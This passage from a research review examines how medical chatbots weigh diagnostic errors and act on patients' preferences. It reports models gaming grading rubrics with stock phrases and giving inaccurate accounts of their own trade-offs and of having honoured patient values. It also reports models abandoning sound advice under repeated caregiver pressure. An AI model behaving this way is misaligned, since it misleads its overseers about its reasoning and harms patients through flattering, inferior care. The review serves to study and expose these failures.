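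Shortening the answers had much less effect, and a 42% cut left the consensus score unchanged. A length adjustment like the one in HealthBench Professional may therefore remove an unfair advantage without restoring the missing judgement. Health-SCORE's answers were about half as long as the original model's, but Yang and colleagues warn that short answers can also exploit a rubric, for example with stock phrases.

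*Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Because the scored criteria vary unpredictably, a fixed template won't reliably earn points, which should discourage formulaic answers. However, the method can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

Training on example answers may be worth reconsidering. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained to imitate good answers from the same rubric collection had a higher consensus score than the untrained model, and its ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1. These gains conflict with the failed attempt by Lyu and colleagues, who used the same family of models but different examples. Imitation also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

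With any training method, developers can exclude some physician-written criteria from training and use them only to check the chatbot. This kind of check revealed the fall from 54.1 to 26.0. It becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly pick the version of a chatbot that does best on the reserved criteria, because those criteria then become a target too, and physicians have to write new ones.

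## Whether models act on the preferences they are given

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she would rather have ten needless biopsies than one missed cancer. Her preference implies having a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above about 9%, so at a 12% risk the chatbot should recommend one. It could also repeat her preference or describe how it usually weighs the two errors, but neither helps her unless it gives that recommendation.

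Language models almost always acknowledge a preference they are given, but they are much less reliable at describing their own trade-offs and at changing a recommendation to fit the preference.

### The costs models report and the costs they use

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate query, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Having both answers let the researchers separate a model's estimate of risk from its values. They used a logit choice model to find the costs of a false negative, a false positive and a deferral that best explained each language model's decisions. They also asked each language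 model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients.

Suppose a model's output puts the probability of disease at 20% and rates a missed diagnosis as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring as equally bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the disease, 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out, and 1 for deferring. Diagnosing has the lowest expected loss, so if the model defers, its decision doesn't match its ratings. The table shows how often decisions matched.

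| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for each case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Some of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the inferred costs to fit these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, which is easy to fit with a very low cost of deferral. But with three options, random guessing would match a third of decisions, and several of the models' own reports matched fewer. Asking a model how it weighs errors is therefore a poor way to audit it. The models often claimed to treat missed diagnoses as much worse than their decisions implied.

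Yamin and colleagues also added the model's own earlier probability to the prompt. A single set of costs then explained 85% to 100% of each model's decisions, but those costs had changed. The models behaved as though deferring had a higher cost than before, although the prompt contained no new information about costs.

### Telling a model which costs to use

The researchers then stated in the prompt how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and inferred the weights again from the new decisions. They measured progress toward the stated ratio in doublings. If a model's decisions originally implied that a missed diagnosis was 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt said 16, a move to 8 would be one of the two doublings needed, or halfway to the target, while a move to 2 would be in the wrong direction.

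When given a preference, the models usually moved in the right direction, but they often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, but it still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it did so in 25%. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Models moved the wrong way more often on the balance between missed diagnoses and false alarms than on the cost of deferring. A patient who said how much she feared a missed cancer could therefore be less likely to be offered a test than if she had said nothing.

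Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, and some do better. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, along with the older GPT-5-mini. The models read 1,248 patient descriptions and decided who should go to an emergency department. Different prompts described a missed emergency as anywhere from a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary visit to 100 times as bad.

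With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of that range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratio when reasoning was off. The Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. Insufficient adjustment would most harm patients with unusual values, because their advice would stay too close to the model's default.

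These results also help explain why ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital in an earlier test. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's own probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. Telling the model that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without more needless visits. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been how the model weighed errors rather than a lack of medical knowledge. However, the evidence is thinner than it looks, because the 64 emergencies in the main analysis were 16 versions each of only four clinical situations.

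Some models' responses also depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 on classifying 768 patients' risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts stated the penalties for missed cases and false alarms in three equivalent wordings, which gave 12 combinations of model and wording. In only two did a bigger penalty for missed cases push answers towards "high" and a bigger penalty for false alarms push them towards "low". These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed with each paraphrase.

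Liu and colleagues could read from the models' internal activity both the patient's risk and which type of error was worse. The models had the information they needed but did not combine it correctly. They are old and had to answer without reasoning first, so the result is more a warning about small systems that hospitals run on their own computers than about the best current ones.

### Preferences in the patient's own words

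Few patients state a ratio, and those in Basu's study instead said things like "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The study used two cases, a person having chemotherapy and a person with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case appeared with one of 12 preference statements or with none. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded, made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. They also reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values.

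The models reported acting on a patient's preferences every time the patient had stated any. But their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 points (Gemini) to 1.1 points (DeepSeek), which is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift of 4 points. The paper also gives these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, apparently after dividing by four twice. For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance which way the advice should move. DeepSeek's advice moved that way every time, GPT's and Claude's 75% of the time, and Gemini's 62.5%.

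The models' ratings also differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 3.5 on average, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs at 2. The choice of model could therefore make more difference to a patient than anything she said about her values.

No clinician judged how far the advice should have moved, so it is hard to say whether the shifts were too small. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative, however strongly the patient feels. The models also rated their own advice, and models describe their own trade-offs badly. With two cases and one answer to each prompt, the differences between models could easily be quirks of those cases.

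Basu tested six prompt changes on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. The advice was in line with five of the eight statements instead of four (62.5% rather than 50%) when the prompt made the model score each treatment against the patient's values, or when it made the model declare its default leaning. Asking the model to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the shift. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. A rubric that rewarded mentioning the patient's goals would probably do little either, since the models already mentioned them every time.

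### Dilemmas that divide doctors

Some choices can't be settled by calculating a threshold. For example, a psychiatrist may have to decide whether to hold a patient against his will to protect him from harm. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 dilemmas of this kind, each with two medically reasonable options. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas and labelled how each option affected four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians then reviewed every dilemma and changed the labels in 18 of them. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each dilemma once. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to each principle.

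The models' explanations usually discussed principles on both sides, but each model's recommendations hardly varied when it was asked again. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. The physicians were much more divided, and on 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The comparison is not quite fair, because one physician answering ten times might be just as consistent as a model. The worry is that a chatbot applies the same priorities to everyone who uses it, whereas patients who see different doctors meet a range of priorities.

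Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The dilemmas stated what the patient or family wanted, so these models gave that information little weight. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the top principle changed for half of the models when Chandak and colleagues had physicians relabel the options. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians.

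The researchers also rewrote the sentences about values in each dilemma. Paraphrasing these sentences changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations from three leading models, whereas reversing their ethical meaning changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to the values and not just to the wording, although nobody knows how many recommendations should have changed. The study did not test whether a model can adopt different priorities when told to. GPT-5.2 and several of the other models have since been succeeded by newer versions, which may have different priorities.

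*Who Gets the Kidney?* found a similar rigidity in older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models agreed with people on easy comparisons between kidney patients, but when people were divided, most models often chose the patient that the majority had not chosen. They gave more weight to years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list than people did. People generally chose a younger patient over one who drank less, but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time.

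People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third option, people used it fairly often, but most models almost never did. People's hesitation can help a hospital committee identify the cases that need discussion.

### Giving way too easily

A model can also follow a preference when it shouldn't. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 cases in which a parent, adult child or pet owner asks for advice about a person or animal in their care. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for a clinically inferior option, such as acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who only spits up. Another language model played the caregiver for up to five turns, and a third judged whether the advice was still appropriate.

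The researchers tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most gave good advice at first but later went along with the caregiver's request for an inferior option. When caregivers made this request in cases that Claude Sonnet 5 had answered well with no preference expressed, it gave inappropriate advice in 7% of them at the first reply, 42% by the second and 70% by the fifth. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, because 19% of its conversations included inappropriate advice by the fifth turn even when the caregiver had no preference. Across the models, asking for the inferior option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points.

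In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues compared a request from the patient with the same request from the patient's son or daughter. The two requests had similar effects. They should have had different effects, because a competent adult may refuse a treatment that would help her, and her son does not have the same authority. The models' responses often lacked even a question about what the patient wanted.

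These findings seem to conflict with the small shifts Basu measured, but the two studies tested different things. Basu's patients said once what mattered to them and left the model to work out the implications. Mishra's caregivers named the treatment they wanted and repeated the request. Pressing for a particular answer may work better than explaining one's values, but patients need the opposite. Training a model to be generally more responsive to users could make this worse.

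### Prompting, training or a separate rule

A developer who has a patient's preference weights can put them in the prompt, train the model to use them, or use a separate rule to combine them with the model's probability.

Prompting is the easiest method, and recent reasoning models follow numerical costs well enough to make it useful. It is also the only one that suits a loosely worded value, such as wanting to stay independent. But the patient can't tell from a fluent answer whether the model has applied her weights correctly, exaggerated them or ignored them.

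In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, using cases from medicine, finance, education and other fields. Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' immediate decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation. The researchers trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

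After the models were trained to write out the calculation, three of them made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions presented in a familiar way. These three already had much of that ability, since asking them to reason step by step before the training had reduced their error rates to between 5% and 8%. The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs, such as a bet instead of an insurance payment. On the least familiar descriptions, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions using step-by-step reasoning.

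Training helped most with a different skill, noticing when a cost was missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant administrative details in half the cases. Without training, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A clinical system needs this skill so that it asks a patient how she feels about a false alarm if she has never said, instead of basing a recommendation on a guess. The best overall design used one model to check whether any costs were missing and another to make the decision. It was right in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six model sizes.

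Training a model on people's choices, instead of on a method of calculation, builds the weights into the model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained models on 3,960 choices by 132 people about which patient should get a kidney, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The accuracy of the best language model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. The language models also learned to choose a coin toss, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were on questions where the person had made a firm choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the tosses people did make. The prompts described the two patients but not the person choosing, so a model could learn only what people in general tend to prefer. Training would also be an impractical way to give a model one patient's weights, because the model would need retraining whenever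 the patient changed their mind.

A separate decision rule avoids that problem. The language model estimates the probability before it sees the patient's weights, and ordinary software compares the estimate with the threshold those weights imply. Changing the weights changes the threshold immediately, and a clinician can check the arithmetic. Once the probability and the weights are known, there seems to be little reason to use a second language model for a calculation that takes one line of code.

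The rule needs accurate probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models in their triage study gave poorly calibrated ones. Suppose a model reports a 20% risk for patients of whom only 8% need emergency care. Someone who considers a missed emergency 9 times as bad as a needless visit has a threshold of 10%, so the rule would send her to hospital even though the true risk is below her threshold. The researchers suggest that hospitals use a sample of cases reviewed by their own clinicians to find the cut-off that works best for a given ratio. That would suit a hospital that uses one ratio for all patients. If each patient has her own ratio, the hospital has to correct the model's probabilities across the whole range, which takes many more reviewed cases.

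A separate rule with corrected probabilities is the best of these methods for choices with a short list of options and measurable outcomes, such as whether to have a biopsy. The language model can still handle the conversation, identify which weights are missing and explain the result. The rule can't help with a dilemma like the psychiatric hold, where nobody has put the competing values on a common scale. In such cases, the model should set out the options and leave the choice to the people involved.

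Whichever method a developer uses, they can easily check it by running the same case twice with different weights. The two men in the biopsy example both have a 10% risk of cancer, but their thresholds are 5% and 20%, so they should get opposite advice. If they get the same advice, the system is not using their answers.
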